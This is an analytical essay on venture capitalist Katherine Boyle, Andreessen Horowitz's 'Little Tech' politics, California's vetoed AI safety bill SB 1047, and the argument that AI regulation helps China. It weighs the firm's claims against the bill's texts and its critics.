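# Katherine Boyle, Andreessen Horowitz and the case against restrictive AI regulation

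## Katherine Boyle's views and her firm's policy

Katherine Boyle is an American venture capitalist and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, where she cofounded American Dynamism, the firm's practice for investing in defence and industrial companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm, also known as a16z, in 2009. It makes money by buying shares in young companies, many of which fail, in the hope that a few grow very large. It is now one of the most active opponents in the United States of laws that would restrict AI development. Its partners mainly argue that such laws protect large companies from small ones and help China. Boyle herself has said little in public about AI rules, and her colleagues have made most of the case against them.

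Regulatory capture happens when incumbents, established companies with a strong position in their market, shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. A licence that costs $10 million, for example, would deter a company of twelve people but not a very large one. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and few companies can afford to train one. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Startups can build on open-weight models without depending on a larger rival, so a rule that discourages developers from releasing them can hurt startups even if it places no duty on startups.

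### From the Washington Post to American Dynamism

Boyle began as a reporter and spent four years at the Washington Post before moving into venture capital, first at Founders Fund and then at General Catalyst, according to Acquired's *Investing in American Dynamism (with Katherine Boyle)* (2022). Aleph's *Katherine Boyle*, the notes to a podcast interview, reports that she co-led General Catalyst's seed practice, which makes the firm's earliest and smallest investments, and that she invested in the first rounds of Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons and surveillance systems, and Vannevar Labs, which makes software for intelligence work. When a16z announced her hiring, it credited her with leading General Catalyst's investments in companies that take on national problems, "from the opioid epidemic to 21st century national security".

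Boyle joined a16z in early 2022 and soon argued, in *Building American Dynamism* (2022), that technologists could stave off national stagnation by building companies that tackle the country's biggest problems. She coined the term "American Dynamism", according to her official a16z biography, *Katherine Boyle*. The term covers both technology companies that serve the US national interest and the a16z practice that invests in them. *Investing in American Dynamism, With Ben Horowitz and Katherine Boyle* (2022), a podcast from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, described the category broadly, as helping companies that support the national interest, solve critical problems and do fundamentally new things. Housing, education and public safety have all counted, but her own board work is mostly in defence and manufacturing. She is a director of Apex Space, Hadrian Automation and Northwood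 Space, and a board observer at Saronic Technologies and Castelion. In 2024 a16z added $600 million to the American Dynamism fund, according to the encyclopedia entry *Katherine Boyle (venture capitalist)*.

Defence was an unfashionable investment in Silicon Valley when Boyle started. In October 2024 she told an audience that people used to laugh her "out of rooms" when she brought it up, and that the war in Ukraine "changed everything" about how young people saw the Pentagon's work (Fortune, 2024). She described the same sudden reversal in an interview that a16z (2026) posted four years after the practice began.

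Investors in defense startups depend on government in a way that most venture capitalists do not. A startup that sells accounting software has thousands of potential customers, but one that builds missiles has essentially one domestic customer, the Department of Defense. The department buys from budgets that Congress sets well in advance, through procedures that suit contractors with long records. A startup can have the better product and still run out of money before the contract arrives. Purchasing rules therefore directly affect whether Boyle's investments pay off, and she regularly discusses procurement. In *Startups & Defense*, Boyle, Hays and Coogan (2025) discussed the Pentagon's reform efforts and the place of startups in national security.

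None of this commits her to a view on AI safety law. A person could easily want the Pentagon to buy faster without wanting California to leave model developers alone. Boyle joined the board of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, in 2023. That makes it reasonable to guess that she is sceptical of regulation in general, but it doesn't show what she thinks about regulating AI.

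### What Boyle has said about AI rules

Her public record on the subject is short, and much of it consists of episode summaries, which give topics and not positions.

In April 2023, Boyle appeared on a16z's health podcast, Raising Health, with David Ulevitch, who leads American Dynamism alongside her. According to the notes to the episode, *Bio x American Dynamism with Katherine Boyle and David Ulevitch*, they discussed building companies in highly regulated industries, why trust matters in procurement, and "how the team thinks about the regulation of AI". Boyle's team was therefore discussing AI rules in public within half a year of ChatGPT's release. The notes don't show what Boyle herself thought of those rules, since they include no views on the subject and Ulevitch and two hosts also took part in the conversation.

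There is no known comparable statement by Boyle on AI rules from 2024, when a16z campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Web searches pairing her name with the bill find no statement for or against it and no posts on X. Search engines cover X poorly, so she may well have made a passing remark that the searches missed, but they would be less likely to miss a sustained public argument from a partner of her standing.

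In *Katherine Boyle*, a long interview, Boyle and LaBossiere (2025) discussed the decline of public service, trust in government, and why suffering and responsibility help people grow. The podcast edition, a16z's *Katherine Boyle* (2025), has seventeen timed segments after the introduction, none of them on AI regulation. The closest is about three minutes on "Florida, Texas, and Regulatory Arbitrage", where regulatory arbitrage means moving to wherever the rules suit you. Boyle lives in Florida and promotes the state energetically, so the segment was probably about where people and companies settle.

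Boyle came closest to the subject when she interviewed Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, in a conversation a16z posted on 4 May 2026. In *Sarah Rogers*, Rogers and Boyle (2026) discussed "the risks of censorship and overregulation" (the episode summary writer's wording) and how governments treat AI both as a national security priority and as a means of global influence. The summary attributes to Rogers the phrase "AI with a Western soul" and the claim that open systems and free expression will shape the future of innovation.

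It is fair to infer that Boyle thinks the overregulation of AI is a risk worth raising at her practice's own summit, but it would be a stretch to infer which rules she has in mind. She has long supported free speech, which she calls essential to American Dynamism, according to her biography on the Aleph podcast. Someone who worries about censorship may object to laws on what a chatbot is allowed to say without particularly objecting to safety tests for frontier models.

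Her colleagues have been much less reticent. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, took the AI policy session at her own practice's American Dynamism Summit in early 2024. In *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young*, Casado (2024) questioned the Indiana Republican on open innovation and American leadership. Casado became the firm's best-known voice against SB 1047. By December of that year he was trying to step back, as the headline of Brice (2024), *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, shows. But in August 2025 he and another general partner, Anjney Midha, discussed the bill again on a podcast. The complaint in getAbstract's abstract of the episode, *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), is that SB 1047 grew out of fears likening AI to nuclear risks and could have stifled open-source development.

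The firm's policy staff includes Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal and policy officer, and Matt Perault, the head of AI policy. They presented a16z's agenda at CSIS, a Washington foreign-policy institute, in the event *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026). The firm also hosts others who share the view on its podcast. Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed regulation there in July, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it.

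### The Little Tech Agenda

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), a manifesto by the firm's two founders dated 5 July 2024, is the nearest thing to an official statement of the firm's politics. Andreessen and Horowitz use "Little Tech" to mean technology startups, as opposed to the Big Tech incumbents, and call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They promise to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who do not, regardless of their party or their views on other issues.

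The founders write as "we" and refer to "our political efforts as a firm". Their manifesto carries the disclaimer that a16z attaches to its posts and podcasts, which states that the views "are those of the individual a16z personnel quoted therein" and not those of a16z Capital Management, the registered investment adviser. This is legal boilerplate, and the manifesto can still reasonably be read as firm policy. But the disclaimer is a reason not to assume that every partner holds every view in the document, which Boyle did not sign.

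Andreessen and Horowitz argue that America led the twentieth century because it was ahead in technology, in its economy and in its military, and that strength in each reinforced the other two. In their view, technology drives growth and equips the armed forces, growth pays for research and weapons, and military dominance keeps hostile powers from crushing the other two. They describe startups as the "vanguard" of American technology, in a line that runs from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla. If they are right, whatever harms startups will eventually weaken the economy and the military too. This reasoning makes the firm's lobbying for young companies a question of national security, and it connects the firm's policy to Boyle's American Dynamism.

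The founders say the threat comes from incumbents. They argue that every dominant company was once a startup that fought its way up, and that it then tries "to pull the rope ladder up behind them" by learning to "wire" the government, gaining political influence and using it to obtain laws and regulations that new companies cannot satisfy. In their view, this leads to monopolies and cartels, then stagnation, then a bitter politics in which one group can gain only at another's expense. As evidence, they point out that productivity is growing more slowly than it did before the 1970s, despite fifty years of computers and the internet, and that prices have soared in education, health care and housing while quality has stagnated.

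That evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The productivity slowdown is real, but economists have several competing explanations for it, and Andreessen and Horowitz do not try to separate regulatory capture from the others. Their three stagnant sectors are heavily regulated, which fits their argument. But software and internet services were lightly regulated for most of the same period, and a few companies still came to dominate those markets, so incumbents clearly have other ways to entrench themselves. The claim that startups are the vanguard also needs some care, since Andreessen and Horowitz themselves say that universities, corporate laboratories and long-term public investment in science play key roles.

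AI regulation takes up very little of the document. Only one of its six complaints about the American government concerns it, that regulators are getting a green light to investigate, prosecute and threaten the AI industry as they had the blockchain industry. Andreessen and Horowitz name no agency or rule, and they do not mention SB 1047, which was then before the California legislature. Boyle's work is much closer to another complaint, that the government as a customer in defence and intelligence is "more wired than ever to favor big incumbents". The remaining four concern blockchain, pressure on banks to drop startups, blocked acquisitions, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of shares not yet sold).

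The founders also list what they would like government to do:

- reform regulation in health care, education and housing, to strip incumbents of the protection they have captured
- rebuild American manufacturing around automation and AI
- let new companies reinvent the military industrial base with autonomous systems and AI
- change environmental rules to encourage nuclear power
- admit more highly skilled immigrants
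- back US technology companies abroad "against a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU"

AI appears twice here, both times as something to build with. Nothing in the list is a proposal for how to regulate it.

The policy staff supplied that part later. In September 2025, Perault and Colin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models, and that open source should stay open. Perault defined the agenda more briefly to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, as whatever policy allows American startups to thrive. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, he wanted to protect them, again, from regulatory capture by large technology companies.

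### The charge of self-interest

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, answered the manifesto within a week. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, argues that the firm's politics follow from its investments. It owns crypto companies, so it wants crypto to regulate itself. It owns AI startups, so it wants light regulation of AI. Its companies need customers, so it favours government contracts, which is why Karpf denies that the partners are really libertarians. And it objects to Big Tech only when Big Tech is competing with its startups, not buying them. He adds that a16z had put nearly $50 million into political action committees since the previous December, most of it into Fairshake, the crypto industry's main one, and that Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democratic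 members of Congress.

The firm's policy fits investors' interests well, and the item on acquisitions is probably the best evidence, because there the interests of investors and of competition can conflict. Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators stop large companies from buying startups. But a startup that Google has bought no longer competes with Google, so anyone mainly concerned with pressure on incumbents would have some reason to welcome the regulators' attitude. An investor would not, since a sale is one of the main ways to get money back out. One reasonable reply is that fewer people would fund startups if they could not sell them. The "little tech" slogan can evidently cover rather different competition policies, since Y Combinator, another startup investor that presents itself as the voice of little tech, listed "market access through antitrust action" among its requests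 to officials in *Why YC went to DC*.

Elsewhere Karpf overreaches. He claims the agenda is a fight against a Federal Trade Commission that prevents outright fraud, and he quotes an FTC warning to companies not to misrepresent what their chatbots are. Andreessen and Horowitz complain about heavy-handed enforcement, but they never object to laws against fraud in their text. Karpf also predicted that the term would fail to stick and that the firm would need a new one by 2026, but it has stuck. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) still argues on behalf of Little Tech, this time against a patchwork of state laws. Axios (2026) reported that Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network, in sponsor's remarks at a summit in June, spoke of "'little tech,' as we like to say". Karpf has since taken part in a Federalist Society programme on the influence of Sand Hill Road (the Californian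 street that is shorthand for venture capital) on the Little Tech Agenda.

The firm's AI holdings make its motive harder to judge than Karpf allows. Besides many small companies, a16z has invested in two large developers, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and in Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. If safety rules entrenched the leading developers, part of the portfolio would benefit. The portfolio therefore does not straightforwardly explain opposition to those rules, though large developers may also prefer fewer rules. "Little Tech" is also an incomplete description of what the firm owns, since its holdings include these large developers as well as Boyle's best-known investments, Anduril and SpaceX, which have been large companies for some time.

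In an essay on why policymakers fail "builders", a16z defends its political programme as a way to give the next generation of entrepreneurs a chance against entrenched interests. It argues that large companies have lawyers, lobbyists and compliance teams to handle a new rule, whereas at a startup's earliest stage "we're regulating people". a16z profits when startups do well, so this defence amounts to saying that the firm's interest and the founders' interest coincide. That is often true, and Karpf's attack on the firm's motives cannot show that the claim about costs is false. Whether a particular AI law would impose those costs on small companies depends on whom it covers and what it requires of them.

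## SB 1047 and the argument that regulation protects large companies

Partners at a16z argued most forcefully that regulation protects large companies when they opposed SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024 to guard against catastrophic harm from AI. The arguments against it in this section come from Boyle's colleagues, chiefly Anjney Midha and Martin Casado.

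### How the argument works

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A company has to hire lawyers, write a safety plan and pay an auditor, and these costs are not much lower for a small company. Suppose complying with an AI law costs $2 million a year. That would be 20% of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million a year, but 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion. Some startups facing that burden will give up or never begin.

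If the law also holds a developer responsible for what other people do with its model, the developer has a reason not to release the weights (the trained parameters), because it cannot control or withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. Startups that would have built on those weights must then buy access from a large developer on that developer's terms, so the incumbents keep the market.

This argument is plausible as a general tendency and isn't specific to AI, but the size of the effect depends on the law. A rule that exempts the $10 million startup imposes no direct costs on it, and new liability deters open release only to the extent that it exceeds what developers already face in court.

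### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a new model counted if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (the compute threshold) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute threshold, but the dollar figure would rise only with inflation.

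Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model for danger. Before release, it had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable severity. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek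 a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

Open-weight developers had most reason to care about the rule for modified models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties itself. Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over modified copies. (The drafting is odd here. Read literally, the definition of a modified copy leaves out fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million. This was probably a slip, and the original developer's testing had to address the risks of later modification in any case.)

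The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to the versions listed in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, so an objection that is right about one version can be wrong about another. The March column below follows the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and the June column mainly follows the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

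| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | As in June |
| Fine-tuning that shifts responsibility | None, as late as May | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
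| Compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no perjury penalty |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | The Division, under a five-member board | Nine-member board and the Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audits | None | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The August 2024 amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show. They also made one duty stricter by requiring audits two years earlier. According to the Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), the most significant change, requested by the frontier developer Anthropic, was that the Attorney General could no longer sue until a critical harm had happened or was imminent. That slightly overstates the change, since the final text ties fines to harm or imminent danger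 but lists injunctions without that condition.

### Midha's objections

In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview that a16z posted on 19 June 2024, Midha (2024) called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation." He predicted that large companies, with their lawyers and lobbyists, would shape its definitions while startups and academics were left out. He was discussing the bill before its August amendments, when it still included the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty and had just gained the $100 million test. He did not estimate the cost of compliance.

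His main technical objection was that a fixed compute threshold would soon cover small developers. He conflated two trends. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less computing, which moves models below a compute threshold. Cheaper computing lets more developers afford 10²⁶ operations, but the bill also had a $100 million cost test, so a model whose computing cost $60 million would be exempt however many operations it took. The objection works much better against the March version, which had no cost test and also covered any model of similar performance, so it could have applied to an efficient startup.

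Midha didn't think the dollar test helped, because nobody knew whether to count data, salaries, earlier training runs or human feedback towards it. The June text mostly settled this by counting the market price of the computing used in training. That leaves out data and salaries, though the text is less clear about earlier runs.

He had a stronger argument against liability for other people's modifications, which he compared to blaming a carmaker when a driver modifies a car and crashes it. Brookings, which defends the bill on most points, concedes that the May version had a problem, since one company could alter another's model indefinitely without taking on any liability. The June version shifted responsibility to the company doing the fine-tuning once it used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which strongly favoured the bill, doubted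 that this was workable. Its analysis cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI had also said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that total. The original developer would have been responsible for a model's safety after any amount of fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the original computation. The committee proposed letting the regulator adjust the threshold from 2027, which postponed the problem. The later change to "reasonable care" probably did more to address it, because a developer can take reasonable care without being able to guarantee the result.

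### Whom the bill covered

Brookings lists four misrepresentations by the bill's opponents. One was that developers would have to prove that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. Midha made a version of this claim when he asked how a developer could "prove a negative". At the time, the bill required reasonable assurance, and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Another, which Y Combinator promoted, was that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified.

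Brookings is less critical of the claim that the shutdown requirement would end open-source AI because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The June wording was ambiguous, and the August amendments limited the requirement to models the developer controls.

The remaining misrepresentation, that the bill applied directly to startups, small businesses and academics, matters most to the capture argument. Brookings attributes one version to a16z, which claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". If the firm was reading the June text, the claim was literally correct, because that text set a compute threshold for fine-tuning but no dollar threshold. But if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would cost about $30 million, which a startup with a $10 million budget could not afford.

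The Assembly committee also found that the bill applied only to models that took more than $100 million of computing to train. It called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to do similar tests. It estimated that the most advanced models at the time used about a tenth of the computation needed to meet the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered any existing model.

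Under this threshold, the smallest developer covered would have spent $100 million on computing for a single model, before paying any staff, so the illustrative $2 million fixed cost would be at most 2% of its spending. The startup with $10 million would have paid none of it. The capture argument against the June and final versions therefore fails as a claim about direct costs to small companies.

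### Growing startups and the models they build on

A good reply is still that a threshold exempts startups only while they stay small. A company that wants to rival OpenAI has to train models on OpenAI's scale, so the bill's duties would have started to apply at about the time it became a serious competitor. The cost of compliance probably would not have stopped it. Compliance would have to cost $20 million to take 20% of a $100 million budget, and Midha offers no evidence that it would cost close to that. Delay might have hurt more, because a young company with one model has nothing to sell while it finishes testing, whereas Google has plenty of other income.

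More seriously, developers below the threshold depend on models above it. Midha pointed to Mistral and Facebook, whose open-weight models other startups build on. An exemption does little for those startups if the developers they rely on stop publishing weights.

Brookings accepts that the bill would have made open release harder where a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. It also notes that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. This supports the bill's critics, because a cautious developer who can't promise that an open model will stay safe might not release it, but it is also a good reason to worry about the release. It is hard to tell how much the bill would have added to existing deterrents, since people can already sue over a lack of reasonable care and the bill concerned only extreme harms.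 It would probably have had some chilling effect on future open models, and this is the strongest part of a16z's case.

### The large companies that opposed it

Most large AI companies opposed SB 1047, despite the argument that it would protect them. Google, Meta and OpenAI were against it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed it. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

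Midha's charge of "blatant regulatory capture" implies that incumbents shaped the rule, and the public opposition of three of the largest is fairly strong evidence against that. A defender of the capture theory can answer that a company may dislike a rule that hurts its rivals even more. On this view, Google would rather have no audits, even if audits would also keep challengers out. That could explain why incumbents opposed a rule that favoured them, but it doesn't show that they shaped it. Meta's opposition is easier to explain, because it published open-weight models and the liability would have fallen on it. But this means that startups and one of the biggest incumbents had the same interest on open models.

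Anthropic did shape the bill, but the change it obtained reduced the burden on every covered developer, including any startup that grew into the category, so it is a poor example of a barrier to entry. The legislature's removal of pricing and access rules better supports the theory that regulation protects large companies. The June version required covered developers and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and it banned unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or access. Those rules would have protected small customers from large suppliers. Midha did not mention them in his interview.

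### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to its official record, the *Assembly Journal* (2024). Some press reports differ; Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the vote as 41 to 9. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to the legislative history on BillSponsor. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the bill had become milder in most respects.

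Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, for reasons that only partly matched a16z's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size when "smaller, specialized models" might prove equally or more dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He thought the thresholds might cover too few models, whereas Midha had feared they would cover too many. Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not mention regulatory capture or the cost of compliance to startups. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he signed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year.

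CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and argued that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". In his office's press release on the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that voluntary safety commitments are unenforceable and that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

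Newsom came closest to a16z's position when he objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model. He said it applied the same strict standards to a large model's most basic functions as to its use in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

### Regulating use, not development

Midha stated the firm's preference for regulating use in its purest form when he called for "zero liability at the model layer". He regards models as neutral tools, like databases, and thinks the law should target the people who misuse them. This approach is attractive because fraud and hacking are already crimes whatever software the criminal uses, and because a small developer would not have to foresee what strangers might do with its work.

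However, zero liability would remove a protection that the public has under current law. California holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and Brookings argues that this standard applies to AI developers.

Casado's version is more moderate. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) proposed a test of "marginal risk", meaning a new class of risk that a technology introduces and existing policy cannot handle. He gave early internet worms as an example. He argued that lawmakers should rely on the rules that already govern other computer systems until researchers understand how the risks of AI differ. He published the piece on 16 December 2024, after the veto, and it does not address any particular version of SB 1047.

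Casado argued that fears about AI had exceeded the evidence, citing the warnings about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many people called too dangerous to release. He wrote that developers had since deployed far more powerful models with minimal effect on security threats. This shows that one alarm was premature, but it is weak evidence about models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked. Casado was also describing the situation at the end of 2024.

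The bill had its own marginal-risk test. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and the March version counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The disagreement is therefore largely about who must produce evidence of new risk, and when. Casado wanted research to establish that risk before lawmakers acted, whereas the bill would have required each developer to look for it before release. Developers have the best access to unreleased models, so requiring them to test would have produced some of the evidence he asked for.

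Use-based law also deals poorly with irreversible harms. A prosecutor can punish someone who releases a pathogen, but only after people have died, and the culprit may be dead or abroad. A startup that caused $500 million of damage could not pay for it. If a model does the damage with little human direction, there may be no malicious user to punish. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them if someone discovers a dangerous use. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for New American Security, a defence think tank, which warned that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

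Testing before release prevents these harms only if the tests find the danger, and Brookings acknowledges that it is difficult to discover everything a frontier model can do. This weakens the case for such tests, but a law that regulates only how models are used would still let a developer release a model after the developer's own tests had shown it to be dangerous.

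## The argument that regulation would help China

Boyle made her clearest known remarks on AI rules in December 2024, in an interview about China on *The Brian Kilmeade Show*, a conservative radio talk programme. The interview took place about three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but she did not mention the bill. She made both of her firm's arguments in the interview, and otherwise said little about AI rules that year.

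### What Boyle told Kilmeade

Kilmeade played a clip of Marc Andreessen, who recalled Biden administration officials telling him not to fund AI startups because the government would allow only two or three companies and would control them. Boyle found this "very concerning" and said that overregulating a new technology produces "big tech cartels". Kilmeade then quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had thought America was a couple of years ahead of China but now thought China had caught up, despite American limits on chip sales. Boyle attributed China's progress to theft. She said that whatever Silicon Valley develops reaches China within weeks or months, so Americans must keep moving faster. Proposals for a "six month pause" or "regulatory practices that slow the innovation in the US" scared her because China would then catch up.

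Boyle opposed a pause and rules that slow innovation. She wanted the government to "fast track" AI into the Department of Defense and to encourage the best engineers to work on defence, as China orders its own to do. She named no bill or agency. The pause was probably the one in the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Boyle did not say whether a duty to test a model or report an accident would also count as a rule that slows innovation. Fox News Radio's summary of the interview leads with the call to fast-track technology and does not mention the pause or regulation.

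She also said that the Biden administration had wanted to stop people from building open-source AI. But her colleagues Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) recall in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that the administration at first treated open models as risky, but that its review concluded the government should monitor them and not restrict them. The Commerce Department published that review in July 2024, five months before Boyle spoke.

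### Her summit sessions on China

Boyle (2024), *The China Threat*, is a session from the American Dynamism Summit in which she questioned Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic member. Boyle only asked questions, and nobody discussed AI safety rules. Both congressmen favoured some restrictions on trade with China. Gallagher wanted to cut off American investment in more Chinese industries and close loopholes in export licensing, because Huawei was recovering in semiconductors partly through access to American technology. Auchincloss wanted to protect cutting-edge semiconductors but had "not been persuaded of basically anything else", because every industry would lobby to be called strategic. He also thought 90% of the questions that matter in the competition are about America itself, such as research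 funding, immigration and how well fifteen-year-olds do maths.

Boyle showed more of her own view at the March 2026 summit, when she interviewed Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the armed forces. She said it felt as if Washington and the people in the room understood that "AI is zero sum" and Silicon Valley did not, and she asked Karp how America could win the race against China. The transcript of The a16z Show's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026) does not name the speakers, but *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) identifies Boyle as the moderator.

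The warning that made the news came from Karp, not Boyle. He predicted that politicians will nationalise AI companies' technology if the companies take away white-collar jobs and also refuse to serve the military. He also recommended that AI companies agree on rules for themselves, as Hollywood did with film ratings, before Washington imposes worse ones. This advice on heading off regulation does not depend on the claim that regulation helps China.

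### The steps of the argument

The full argument has four steps:

1. A safety rule slows American developers or raises their costs.
2. The rule does not bind Chinese developers.
3. The American lead therefore shrinks.
4. A smaller lead costs the United States military and economic power.

Boyle argued for steps 3 and 4, saying that China would catch up and that AI is "a literal arms race". She assumed step 1, since she objected to rules that slow innovation without showing which rules do so. Kilmeade supplied step 2 by telling her that China was not slowing down, and she did not dispute it. Karp defended only step 4, arguing that the alternative to American military superiority is Chinese or Russian power. Senator Todd Young came close to step 1 in his summit interview with Casado, saying that senators wanted a light touch to avoid constraining an industry in which America led.

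Colin McCune made this argument on a16z's podcast in 2025. He said nuclear regulation had left America with two or three new power plants in fifty years, though nobody had intended that. If the country had regulated AI the same way, he said, "We lose to China."

### How much a rule would slow developers

McCune's comparison fits a licensing system, in which developers need an agency's approval before they build. It fits SB 1047 poorly because that bill let developers write their own safety plans and train models without a permit. The length of the delay matters a great deal, but none of these speakers gives a figure or cites a study that measured it.

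Ramaswamy and Perault come closest to an empirical claim when they write that wary policymakers "likely slowed" American open-source AI after 2022 and helped China take the lead in it. They give no estimate, and they note that the proposals they have in mind failed, so any effect must have come from developers' fear of future rules. That is possible, but the timing doesn't fit well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed model when Meta published its weights in July 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the legislature. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind at its release, after the federal government had spent more than a year encouraging open models. If fear of regulation had been the main obstacle, the gap should have narrowed once the fear eased. But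 two models are far too few to settle the matter, and companies have commercial reasons for keeping their best work closed.

Rules can also cause different kinds of delay. If testing holds back every release by two weeks while staff keep developing the next model, the American lead shrinks by two weeks and no further. If a rule makes all development 10% slower, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year, so a three-month lead is gone in two and a half years. A six-month pause would erase a three-month lead if Chinese developers kept working at the same pace. Boyle's objection is therefore strong against a pause that only Americans observe, but much weaker against duties like those in SB 1047, which mostly resemble the two-week delay, unless compliance also takes researchers away from their work.

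### Whether Chinese developers escape

American law cannot control what a laboratory in Beijing trains, but it can cover any developer whose model people use in America. Ramaswamy and Perault of a16z object that early versions of New York's RAISE Act applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and so to open-source developers anywhere in the world. On that reading, the act would have covered Chinese developers too. New York would have had trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets, so step 2 still holds in practice for many Chinese firms, but it is weaker for any that want American business customers.

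China also regulates AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. The state is mainly concerned with political content, and the measures exempt research and systems not offered to the public in China. Chinese developers are therefore regulated, contrary to what Americans sometimes suppose, but this doesn't show that Beijing would slow the training of frontier models.

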